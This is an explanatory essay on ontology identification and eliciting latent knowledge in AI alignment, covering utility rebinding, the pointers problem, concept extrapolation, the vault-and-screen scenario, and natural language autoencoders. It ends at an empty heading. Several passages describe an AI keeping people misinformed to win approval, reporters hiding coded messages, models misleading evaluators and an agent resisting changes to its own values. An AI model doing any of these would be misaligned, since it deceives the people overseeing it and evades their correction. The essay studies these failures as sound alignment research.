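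Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. The first is an unknown substrate, meaning the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon in terms of protons and protons in terms of quarks, but quarks may be made of something else. The second is an unknown representation. Even programmers who know exactly what diamonds are may not know how to find them in the agent's model. For instance, AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its input, and no general rule can locate diamonds inside an arbitrary program.

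The programmers could restrict the agent to models made of atoms, in which carbon is always type 6. They could then easily write a utility function that counts type-6 objects bonded to four others. But suppose the agent runs experiments whose results depend on nuclei. It can't consider a universe with nuclei, so it settles on the simplest explanation that uses only atoms, which is that an enormous computer simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to maximise the diamond outside this imaginary computer, and nobody can easily predict what it would do in our universe.

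Yudkowsky describes such an agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. The comparison is exact, as a short calculation shows. The agent chooses between actions a and b by calculating

Σ P(h) · [U(h, a) − U(h, b)], summed over all hypotheses h

where P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis about the universe and U(h, a) is the utility of action a if that hypothesis is true. Hypotheses with quarks add nothing to the sum if their probability is zero. They also add nothing if the agent considers them likely but its utility function gives every outcome in them the same value. Even an agent that was 99.9 percent sure of quarks would then base every decision on the remaining 0.1 percent.

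A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would count those. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding. When he wrote, nobody had proposed a formula for it. He also expected the problem to appear long before an agent discovered new physics. An agent with limited computing power would represent an aeroplane by its wings rather than its atoms, and it might change how it represents diamonds because it had found a more efficient way.

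One possible remedy is to search the new model after every update for something that fits a description, such as "things bound to four similar things". But this description also fits silicon crystals, in which each atom is bonded to four others. The programmers could instead define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, but cameras and photographers also cause those pictures.

### When rebinding is a value judgement

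Even an agent that knows all the facts may have several ways to rebind a word. "Carbon" could become "a nucleus with six protons" or "a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons", and the agent can't choose between them from its old type-6 records. A carbon-14 diamond has full value under the first definition and none under the second.

The choice affects ordinary diamonds too. About 1.1 percent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. Under the narrower definition, an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, which is true of about

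0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95

of the atoms in a natural diamond. An agent using this definition might therefore destroy perfectly good diamonds to rebuild them from purer carbon.

Yudkowsky compares the carbon-14 question to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they know that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature with only some of them. A chimpanzee has a brain built much like a human one and may be capable of planning and empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities implies an answer to that question, even if its author was thinking only of humans.

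Yudkowsky suggests separating the part of rebinding that looks technical, such as making sure that at least carbon-12 still counts, from the treatment of borderline cases. An automatic method like de Blanc's doesn't separate them. It would assign a number to a carbon-14 diamond, just as it did to each square of the corridor, without anyone judging whether that number was right.

### The pointers problem

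In the corridor and diamond examples, programmers wrote the old model and can inspect it, but human values depend on models in people's heads, which nobody can read directly. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that this is the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

Wentworth's starting point is that people value things they can't observe. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy and never find out whether this is so. In technical terms, a person's utility u depends on latent variables X. The person can act only on an estimate, the average utility over what they think X might be:

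E[u(X)]

An AI that maximises this estimate may do so by keeping people misinformed. Suppose it shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks which world is better. One world has a genocide under way, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. The person gives a world a low ranking only when its pictures show mass graves, and such pictures usually come from news reports. The AI may then learn to prefer unreported killings to reported ones.

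To maximise u(X) itself, the AI has to know what X refers to. "Tree" is a fairly easy case, because trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognise and use for prediction. "Ghost" is harder, because if someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, no description of the real world determines whether that wish has come true. The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the variables in the person's values.

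Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't get around this, because an action may not fit into their model either. A premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering could not have represented the question. The AI also can't rely on people's choices, which reveal little about how much they value things they can't affect.

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argued that researchers should treat changes in an agent's ontology as several problems of different difficulty. Moving from atoms to nuclei gives a model more detail, and theories that explain large things by their parts may help with the translation. But if an agent's task is to find someone's sister and there is no sister, more detail won't help. Pärnpuu also describes how people cope with such changes. A Christian who helps the poor because the Bible says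 so may lose her faith but keep helping them out of concern for the common good. That goal has a new basis, but she may give up going to church.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

A concept can also stop working because the world has changed. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the concepts behind a goal break down, whatever the cause. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light waves. When they gave it up, some of the results based on it still held, but physicists had to find a new framework and extend those results to it.

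*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and decay of the brain always followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again. A police robot with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who were about to recover. Franklin and colleagues argue that all human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of features that usually occur together, so for any of them, a new situation could arise in which some features are present without the others. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

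Aligned AI tested a simple version with images. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a training set in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". These pictures don't determine whether a program trained on them should classify faces or words. The program also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words, so that a person can choose the intended one.

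The company's method scored 0.925 when only 10 percent of the unlabelled pictures had such conflicts, and averaged 0.903 across rates from 0 to 30 percent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that gets the two familiar combinations right and guesses on the other two will score 0.75. A commenter also pointed out that the task resembles ordinary clustering, since a program could sort the pictures into four groups and then work out the two possible rules from them.

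Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, where it gets a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

The researchers' program, called ACE, first collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards. By comparing these images with the training data, it produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to the coin and to the right end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at an example image for each goal and chose the coin, which gave the agent one bit of information. That agent then practised in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. The researchers tested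 each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Reached the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50 |
| Standard training | 59.13 |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70 |

ACE changed the agent's behaviour. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the best agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, and the results don't show how often monsters or lava were the cause. The researchers' claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge therefore seems too strong. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check.

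An easier solution for this particular game is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even a little variation is enough to produce the intended goal. However, developers can do this only if they have noticed that the coin is always at the right end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate how an AI can learn the wrong goal from training.

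The best independent evidence comes from Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They tested two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, which use unlabelled data to find several rules that fit the same training examples. In one test, every training picture joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. D-BAT worked best when all the unlabelled pictures reversed this pairing, because it looks for a second rule that disagrees with the first everywhere. DivDis worked best when half of them did, because it looks for a rule that is statistically independent of the first. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Someone who hasn't yet identified the two features can't know how often the unlabelled data reverses their pairing, and so can't easily choose the right method.

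Looking for more than two rules gave no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues also assumed a perfect judge would pick the best rule found, but even a perfect judge can't pick a rule the method missed. Likewise, the person who chose between ACE's two goals couldn't pick a goal ACE had missed.

These experiments test only part of an ontological crisis. The CoinRun agent could see both the coin and the wall from the start, and it had to find out which one mattered. The goal "stand on the third square" is ambiguous in the same way. The atom-only system can't even list "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" as candidates until its model includes protons and neutrons.

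### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to rebind its goal could ask the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky thinks asking would be better than pursuing a mixture of the possible meanings. The CoinRun results fit his view, since the agent did better after a human chose between the two goals once than when it pursued the average of both. CoinRun is a mild test, though, because an agent can satisfy both goals by getting the coin and then going to the right, whereas it can't make the same diamond entirely from carbon-12 and entirely from carbon-14.

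However, an agent that has to ask its programmers must first find them. If its goal system defines a programmer as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it needs to rebind "programmer" before it can ask how to rebind "carbon". Defining programmers as whoever sends messages through a particular channel brings back the problem with sensory goals, since the agent or someone else could take over the channel. Yudkowsky also suggests identifying the programmers as the causes of the agent's code, but the agent would have to find those causes in each new model.

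A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the difficulty comes from writing definitions by hand. An agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could use the same process to find programmers in its new model. The commenter thought it more likely that the agent's beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics, just as people didn't lose track of their friends when physicists discovered quantum mechanics. The commenter agreed that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the real world, but thought the diamond example was a strange way to approach that problem.

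An agent that can find its programmers still has to put the question in terms they understand, which is difficult if the question depends on a concept they lack.

### Would a system that learned from people face this problem?

The commenter's objection applies well to language models. They learn words like "carbon" and "person" from how people use them in a huge amount of text, rather than from definitions written for them. That text includes textbooks that explain atoms in terms of nuclei and debates about whether chimpanzees are persons. If someone tells such a model to run a company in a way its owners would accept, it can probably predict quite well what they would count as the company and what they would accept. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 that some researchers think AI models are converging on a single way to represent the world as they grow more powerful, but that representation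 could still differ from people's.

Critics answer that predicting what people mean is different from having a goal defined in those terms. They give the example of a system that models the world as quantum fields and learns to match a philosopher's moral judgements. It could do this by representing what the philosopher believes or by tracking the sound waves in the philosopher's room, and training would reward both equally. If it tracks the sound waves, its goal will still depend on them after the philosopher leaves, when they no longer carry any judgements.

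Defenders reply that developers test models on examples held back from training, and that a model whose goal is tied to the sound in one room should fail such tests. Critics respond that a person must supply the right answer for every test example, so none can show what the system does when no person is there to judge. This is a reason for caution, but a system that reasons in quantum fields is very unlike a language model, and the example doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

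A system might also protect its own goal. A reply in the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* considers an agent that already makes most decisions according to how many diamonds they will produce. Such an agent will reject a change to its own values that would lead to no diamonds. This is a good reason to expect it to keep diamonds as its goal, but we still can't infer whether it will count carbon-14 toward that goal, because it judges the consequences with whatever concept of diamond it has at the time.

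A small mismatch matters more the harder the system pursues its goal. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, says that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough for a powerful optimiser, because the optimiser will seek out the cases where the approximation is wrong. A chatbot with a slightly odd idea of "person" may rarely cause trouble, but a system that redesigns society around the same idea could do great harm.

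Learning human concepts perfectly wouldn't solve the problem either, because those concepts also have gaps. A model trained only on text from before 1900 could learn exactly what people then meant by "death" and still have no basis for deciding whether a patient is dead when a surgeon has stopped their heart. People had to decide what the word should mean in these cases, and Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments spend much of their time on such decisions.

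## How can people question a system whose concepts they lack?

People can train an AI system to answer questions in human terms, but they can check only the answers about situations they understand. No known training method guarantees honest answers about other situations. Since 2021, researchers have worked out when human feedback still reveals what people want, how to test for a concept missing from a human list of concepts, and how to turn a model's internal activity into English. The English often identifies an internal state without describing it correctly.

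### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many sensors and machines. Its predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system searches through many plans and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people.

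Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and block the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The predicted video would look perfect. But if the predictor arrives at that video by predicting the screen, its internal state must contain information about the screen. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge.

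"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers adding a second component, the reporter, to find out what the predictor knows. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly when they don't.

### Direct translator and human simulator

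At least two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the information in the predictor's model into human concepts. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these places contains them. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and reports that belief.

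| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| The thief takes it behind a screen that shows the diamond | no | no | yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters give the right answer. They can't label the third, because the video fools them too. So if the training labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly. If someone mislabels a case, the human simulator fits better, because it makes the same mistake.

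Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator. They want a method that works in the worst case, because one that works on current systems may fail soon after systems overtake people. They therefore reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They also judge a reporter only on plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the pedestal is empty, and not on questions like whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond.

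### When better labels run out

One way to separate the two reporters is to collect correct labels for cases that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera and record what really happened. Suppose people could discover a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, still answers correctly, even though it would miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

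AI assistants could help people learn that physics. But some kinds of knowledge may be much easier to gain by training a neural network than by doing science. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does may be far harder to train than one that only predicts the folded shape. Human understanding might then never catch up with the predictor.

Finally, people could search for the model of the world that predicts the video best, and adopt that model themselves. In the report's worst case, the best model contains none of the familiar concepts, not even "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the video very well but have no way to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving from aliens the program that simulates our universe. We might eventually find ourselves in it, and the match might then seem obvious.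 But they had no general procedure for recognising the right match in any model a search might find.

### Three kinds of mismatch

An AI's concepts may be at a lower or higher level than ours. It might represent atoms where people think of solid objects and liquids. Or it might predict the future of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes or wants. Such an AI should still be able to predict what individual people will say, which is all that a human simulator needs.

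The third possibility is that the AI's concepts don't correspond neatly to ours. A person might not even recognise them as concepts. Christiano and colleagues worry most about this case. They point to large language models, where researchers recognise some of the internal computations but don't recognise many others.

### Penalising complexity

If both reporters fit the training answers, developers might still favour the direct translator by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world and a way to draw conclusions from it, while a direct translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor.

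Suppose, for illustration, that describing the human model takes 1,000 pages, the questions involve 50 concepts, and explaining how to find each concept in the predictor takes one page. The translator then takes 50 pages and the simulator 1,000, so the penalty favours the translator.

Now suppose the predictor is much larger and represents the world in much finer detail. To count the people in a room, the translator may have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and then solid bodies. If each concept takes 30 pages, the translator needs 1,500 pages. The simulator still needs only 1,000 because the human model hasn't changed, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

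Training a separate reporter for each question would help, because a translator for a single concept needs only 30 pages. But Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how long an explanation of even one concept could get. They admit that the example with layers of physics isn't realistic and can't continue forever. The example shows that a complexity penalty can fail, but it doesn't show that one usually would.

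*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats penalising computation time as more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a direct translator can reuse the result, while a human simulator has to redo the reasoning using the human's model. This advantage could disappear if the training questions are easy to reason about, or if the translator has to search a large part of a predictor with, say, 10¹³ variables.

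### A contest for better ideas

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and found a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

One idea was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up the screen faster in each successive video, until it goes up between two frames. At that point, a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator keeps answering "stolen". But the penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the situation it describes.

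Another idea was to reward a reporter if a second AI could use its answers, usually to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help with this, but a reporter could also help by hiding coded information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

### Would honest answers be enough?

Even a perfect direct translator leaves out whatever human concepts don't cover. Suppose a plan releases microscopic machines that gradually influence people's decisions, and nobody has a concept of such machines. Every answer about people and buildings could be true without revealing the machines.

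A good reply to this worry is that things people can't conceive of mostly matter to them through effects they can conceive of. For example, someone could ask whether people will still be making their own decisions in ten years, and a system that had predicted the machines' effects could honestly answer no.

Someone has to think of the right question. Suppose a surgical robot can turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. All the dog's organs work, so the robot might answer "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" But the dog will starve because its mirrored body can't use ordinary food. An owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules has no reason to ask whether the dog can still live on ordinary food. Turning a diamond into its mirror image, by contrast, does no harm. A system needs a model of what people value in dogs and diamonds to select which changes to mention.

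### Later experiments

In experiments, people have sometimes rewarded an AI for something they wrongly believed it had done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that language models could mislead evaluators about the quality of answers and programs when the evaluators had limited time or expertise.

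Other researchers have tried to read latent knowledge directly from language models' internal states. Several groups found directions in these states that predict whether a statement is true, sometimes when the model's output is false. Liu and colleagues (2023) offered other interpretations of such findings. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used a model's internal state to predict when a harmful hidden behaviour would be triggered. In all these experiments, researchers looked for something people already had a concept of, so the experiments don't test cases where the overseer lacks the concept.

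### Learning from mistaken feedback

Lang and Forré ask what an overseer can learn from people who misjudge what happened. They represent a person's ontology as a function λ that gives the strength of each feature the person cares about in a possible outcome x. The person's values are a list of weights R, one for each feature. The true value of an outcome is

G(x) = R · λ(x)

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. But the person sees only an observation o and forms a belief ε(o) about the features. The feedback is therefore

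score(o) = R · ε(o)

Nobody can write down all the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré suggest using the AI's larger set instead. Let λ̂(x) be the AI's features for an outcome, and ε̂(o) the person's beliefs expressed in those features. A linear ontology translation is a fixed table of multipliers Ψ that converts the AI's features into the person's for every outcome:

Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ

The symbol ∘ means "applied to the result of". The translation must also convert the beliefs correctly, so that Ψ ∘ ε̂ = ε.

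The vault can serve as a small example. Suppose the AI represents a stone by its shares of carbon-12, carbon-14 and glass, in that order. The owner knows nothing about neutrons and thinks only of carbon and glass. The translation adds the two kinds of carbon together:

Ψ(a, b, c) = (a + b, c)

The owner values a stone of pure carbon at 5 and one of pure glass at −1. The owner scores four stones:

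| Stone | AI's features | Owner's features | Owner's belief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diamond | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Obvious piece of glass | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Convincing glass copy | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Carbon-14 diamond | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |

An overseer who matched the scores to the actual stones would see one score of −1 and one of 5 for glass, and might value it at their average, 2. An overseer who knew the owner's beliefs would attribute the 5 to carbon, because the owner mistook the glass copy for a diamond. That overseer would value the copy at −1, although the owner gave it a 5.

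In the AI's features, the overseer has to find three weights, for carbon-12, carbon-14 and glass. The first three stones give 5 for carbon-12 and −1 for glass, but carbon-14 could have any weight, so the larger set of features leaves more to find out. The fourth stone determines that weight, because the owner believed the stone was carbon and ε̂ can record that belief as (0, 1, 0), which Ψ converts into (1, 0). The weights are then 5, 5 and −1, and the overseer can value any mixture of the three materials.

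The owner never needs a concept of neutrons, and Ψ has to exist, but nobody has to write it down. Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the scores cover enough different beliefs. They cover enough if, for every possible outcome, the AI's features are a weighted sum of the beliefs ε̂ about the observations that people scored.

This condition fails when people never notice something they care about. Suppose the owner would mind that carbon-14 is radioactive but doesn't know that any of the stones are radioactive. Radioactivity is then a feature in λ that never appears in ε, and a correct ε̂ has to record the fourth stone as (1, 0, 0). The weight for carbon-14 is unknown again. Lang and Forré give the example of a reviewer who misses a security flaw in a piece of code. A rule that rewards such flaws fits all of the reviewer's scores. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewer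 spots the flaw rules out that rule.

Lang and Forré propose applying the theory by using a capable model's internal state for λ̂. For ε̂, a developer could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version of it. A human simulator is useful here because the overseer uses it to interpret feedback rather than to answer questions. They have not tested this part of their proposal and consider it the most speculative, because a model can imitate a person's answers without its internal state matching the person's beliefs.

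The proposal also assumes that an exact linear translation exists. That isn't certain even for familiar concepts, since models represent some of them on circles or spirals. Such a translation seems least likely when the two sets of concepts have no clean relation, which is the case that worries Christiano and colleagues most.

### Concept frustration

An overseer might first want to know whether the human list of concepts is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose looking for contradictions between the concepts on the list. They imagine someone who believes the earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which contradicts that expectation because the person's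 concepts leave out depth.

To turn this into a test, the researchers train two models on the same internal states of a larger network. One predicts the concepts on the human list and uses only those to make its decision. The other, a sparse autoencoder, finds directions in the internal states without any human labels. Let Z₁₂ be the similarity between two listed concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ their similarities to a direction j that the autoencoder found. The three are frustrated if

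sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ)

For a traveller on the surface, the two distances are opposed, so the left side is negative. Depth is opposed to both distances, so the right side is the product of two negative numbers, which is positive. The two sides have different signs, so the three quantities are frustrated.

Ordinary similarity depends on the angle between two directions, whether or not those directions matter for the decision. The researchers therefore also use a task-aligned measure. They train an unrestricted classifier on the same decision and give more weight to directions that strongly change its output, especially where the classifier is unsure. For two directions q and d, the unscaled similarity changes from qᵀd to qᵀFd, where F contains these weights.

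One experiment compared simulated flat and round earths, with 50 runs of each, on the task of deciding whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The task-aligned frustration score was higher on the round earth (p = 0.0054), while the ordinary score did not clearly differ (p = 0.118). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the shape of the earth had no effect.

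The first figure is somewhat flattering. The researchers tried five definitions of "where the classifier is unsure" and kept the one with the strongest result, although the other four pointed the same way. There is also a problem with the simulated data. In a round earth of radius 1, a point at distance r from the centre and angle θ from the North Pole has distances rθ and r(π − θ) from the poles. At any fixed depth the two are exactly opposed. But the simulation drew depths evenly all the way to the centre, and the covariance over all points is then

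(1/3) · 2 − (π/4)² ≈ 0.05

This corresponds to a correlation of about +0.14, so overall the two distances tended slightly to rise and fall together. Their raw correlations don't meet the condition for frustration, so the simulation supports the explanation less directly than it seems to.

In a second set of 600 simulated datasets, the researchers directly controlled the correlations. Frustration made the model with the human concept list less accurate but did not significantly affect the unrestricted classifier. The task-aligned score again detected frustration, but the ordinary score did not do so reliably.

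Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. In 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, positive and negative sentiment were opposed, but both rose with the intensity of the sentiment. In 887 photographs of gulls and terns, white upperparts went with a gull-like shape, and a solid wing pattern went with white upperparts but not with a gull-like shape. In both tasks, the first two concepts were more frustrated when the third (intensity or wing pattern) was missing from the list than when the researchers added it (p = 0.0488 for each). The ordinary measure showed no difference.

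These results barely meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and they come from ten training runs per task that shared most of their data. The researchers also chose the missing concepts themselves, knowing that they would cause frustration. The test would not detect a missing concept that causes no contradiction. For example, ice-cream sales, sunburn and temperature all rise together, so a list without temperature would pass. When the test flags a direction, someone still has to work out what it means.

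### Putting internal activity into words

Several recent methods use a language model to describe another model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about activations, such as which secret word a model is hiding. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a copy has an advantage simply because it uses the same internal representations, while a different model would first need to align its representations with those of the model it describes.

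An activation oracle can fail to report a concept that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore separates whether a concept is present from whether an oracle can put it into words. When a concept needs more than one token, a method has to produce a phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests this ability with incomplete sentences that a model can finish only through a particular intermediate concept, so the researchers know which phrase to expect.

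Natural language autoencoders don't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first, V, turns an activation h into English text, and the second, R, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(V(h))‖

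This resembles the contest idea of rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI guess the internal state, and the same objection applies. The error doesn't depend on whether the text is true or even readable, so a private code would work just as well. The developers do encourage English by first training both models on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

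The texts do carry useful information. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that they became more informative during training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models by putting into words how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

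But the texts also contain false claims about what the model has read, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these did not become rarer with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related experiment by Chalnev, which shows how a text can identify an activation without describing it well. The texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

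The starting point also matters a great deal. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a claim implausible if, for example, it says a baking recipe is about dogs. Training, which rewarded reconstruction, raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent when the models started from implausible explanations, and lowered it from 21 to 7.6 percent when they started from plausible ones.

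Part of the problem may be that R must guess a single activation. Suppose one text fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 one-eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training does not favor either text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes predicting the whole range of activations that fit a text. In three families of models, this slowed the growth of unsupported details without making the explanations less useful.

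Most of these checks compare the text with something people already know, such as a secret word or the passage the model has just read. When no ordinary word fits, reconstruction is the main check left, and both a description and a code can pass it. Suppose a system has discovered neutrons and its overseer knows only atoms. "A heavier kind of carbon" and "stone type 14" could both let R recover the activation. The overseer could test which phrase conveys the concept by giving each one to people who have never seen the system's output and asking them to sort new stones with a scale. Only "a heavier kind of carbon" would help them.

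## When is translation between two ontologies guaranteed?

Two agents can make the same predictions using very different concepts, so equal predictions don't guarantee that one agent's concepts translate into the other's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that the concepts guaranteed to translate are those that explain everything two parts of the world reveal about each other and can be worked out from either part alone. Real AI systems only partly meet the theorem's assumptions, and researchers disagree about how similar the concepts of different systems have become.

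### Rival translations of "Gavagai"

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether speakers agree. The linguist must first work out which word means "yes", for example by repeating speakers' remarks back to them and seeing how they usually respond.

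Suppose speakers of another language agree to "gavagai" exactly when an English speaker would agree to "rabbit". The word might still mean a stage of a rabbit, a brief slice of the animal's life, because a stage is present whenever a rabbit is. The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains why further questions don't settle the matter. A linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first need to translate "is the same as". If those words could also mean "belongs to the same animal as", a "yes" fits both translations of "gavagai".

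Quine concluded that complete translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict one another. He also thought that translations can differ less when a sentence depends more directly on what the speaker perceives, so a sentence about a passing rabbit leaves less room for disagreement than a theoretical one.

Quine allowed only behaviour as evidence and thought it inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head, even if someone could. AI researchers can look inside a model, which gives them evidence that the linguist lacks, though they still have to interpret it. Quine's argument also doesn't establish which concepts people can translate safely or when a difference matters. For example, a linguist who confuses rabbits with rabbit stages can still communicate well enough to order dinner.

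### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the more extreme idea that an entire way of thinking could be untranslatable. To treat someone's sounds as speech, we have to attribute beliefs and intentions to them, and we can hardly attribute complex beliefs without translating their words. Davidson also rejected defining an alien scheme as one that is mostly true but untranslatable. He argued that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation, because to say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the condition in our own language.

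Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we should wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

Davidson accepted that translation can partly fail, as when one language has a word that nothing in another matches, but we can recognise such a gap only because we can translate most of what surrounds it. In his example, a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of sailing boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently, and the second explanation is more likely if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view. We choose between such explanations by assuming that other people are right about most things. In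 Davidson's view, no evidence can force us to conclude that a disagreement lies in someone's beliefs rather than their concepts.

This argument doesn't rule out the failures that matter most here. The atom-only system agrees with a chemist about nearly every diamond, so translation between them mostly succeeds, but the system can't represent carbon-14. General agreement makes it possible to understand such a failure, but doesn't prevent it or show where to look for it.

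### Mediation and redundancy

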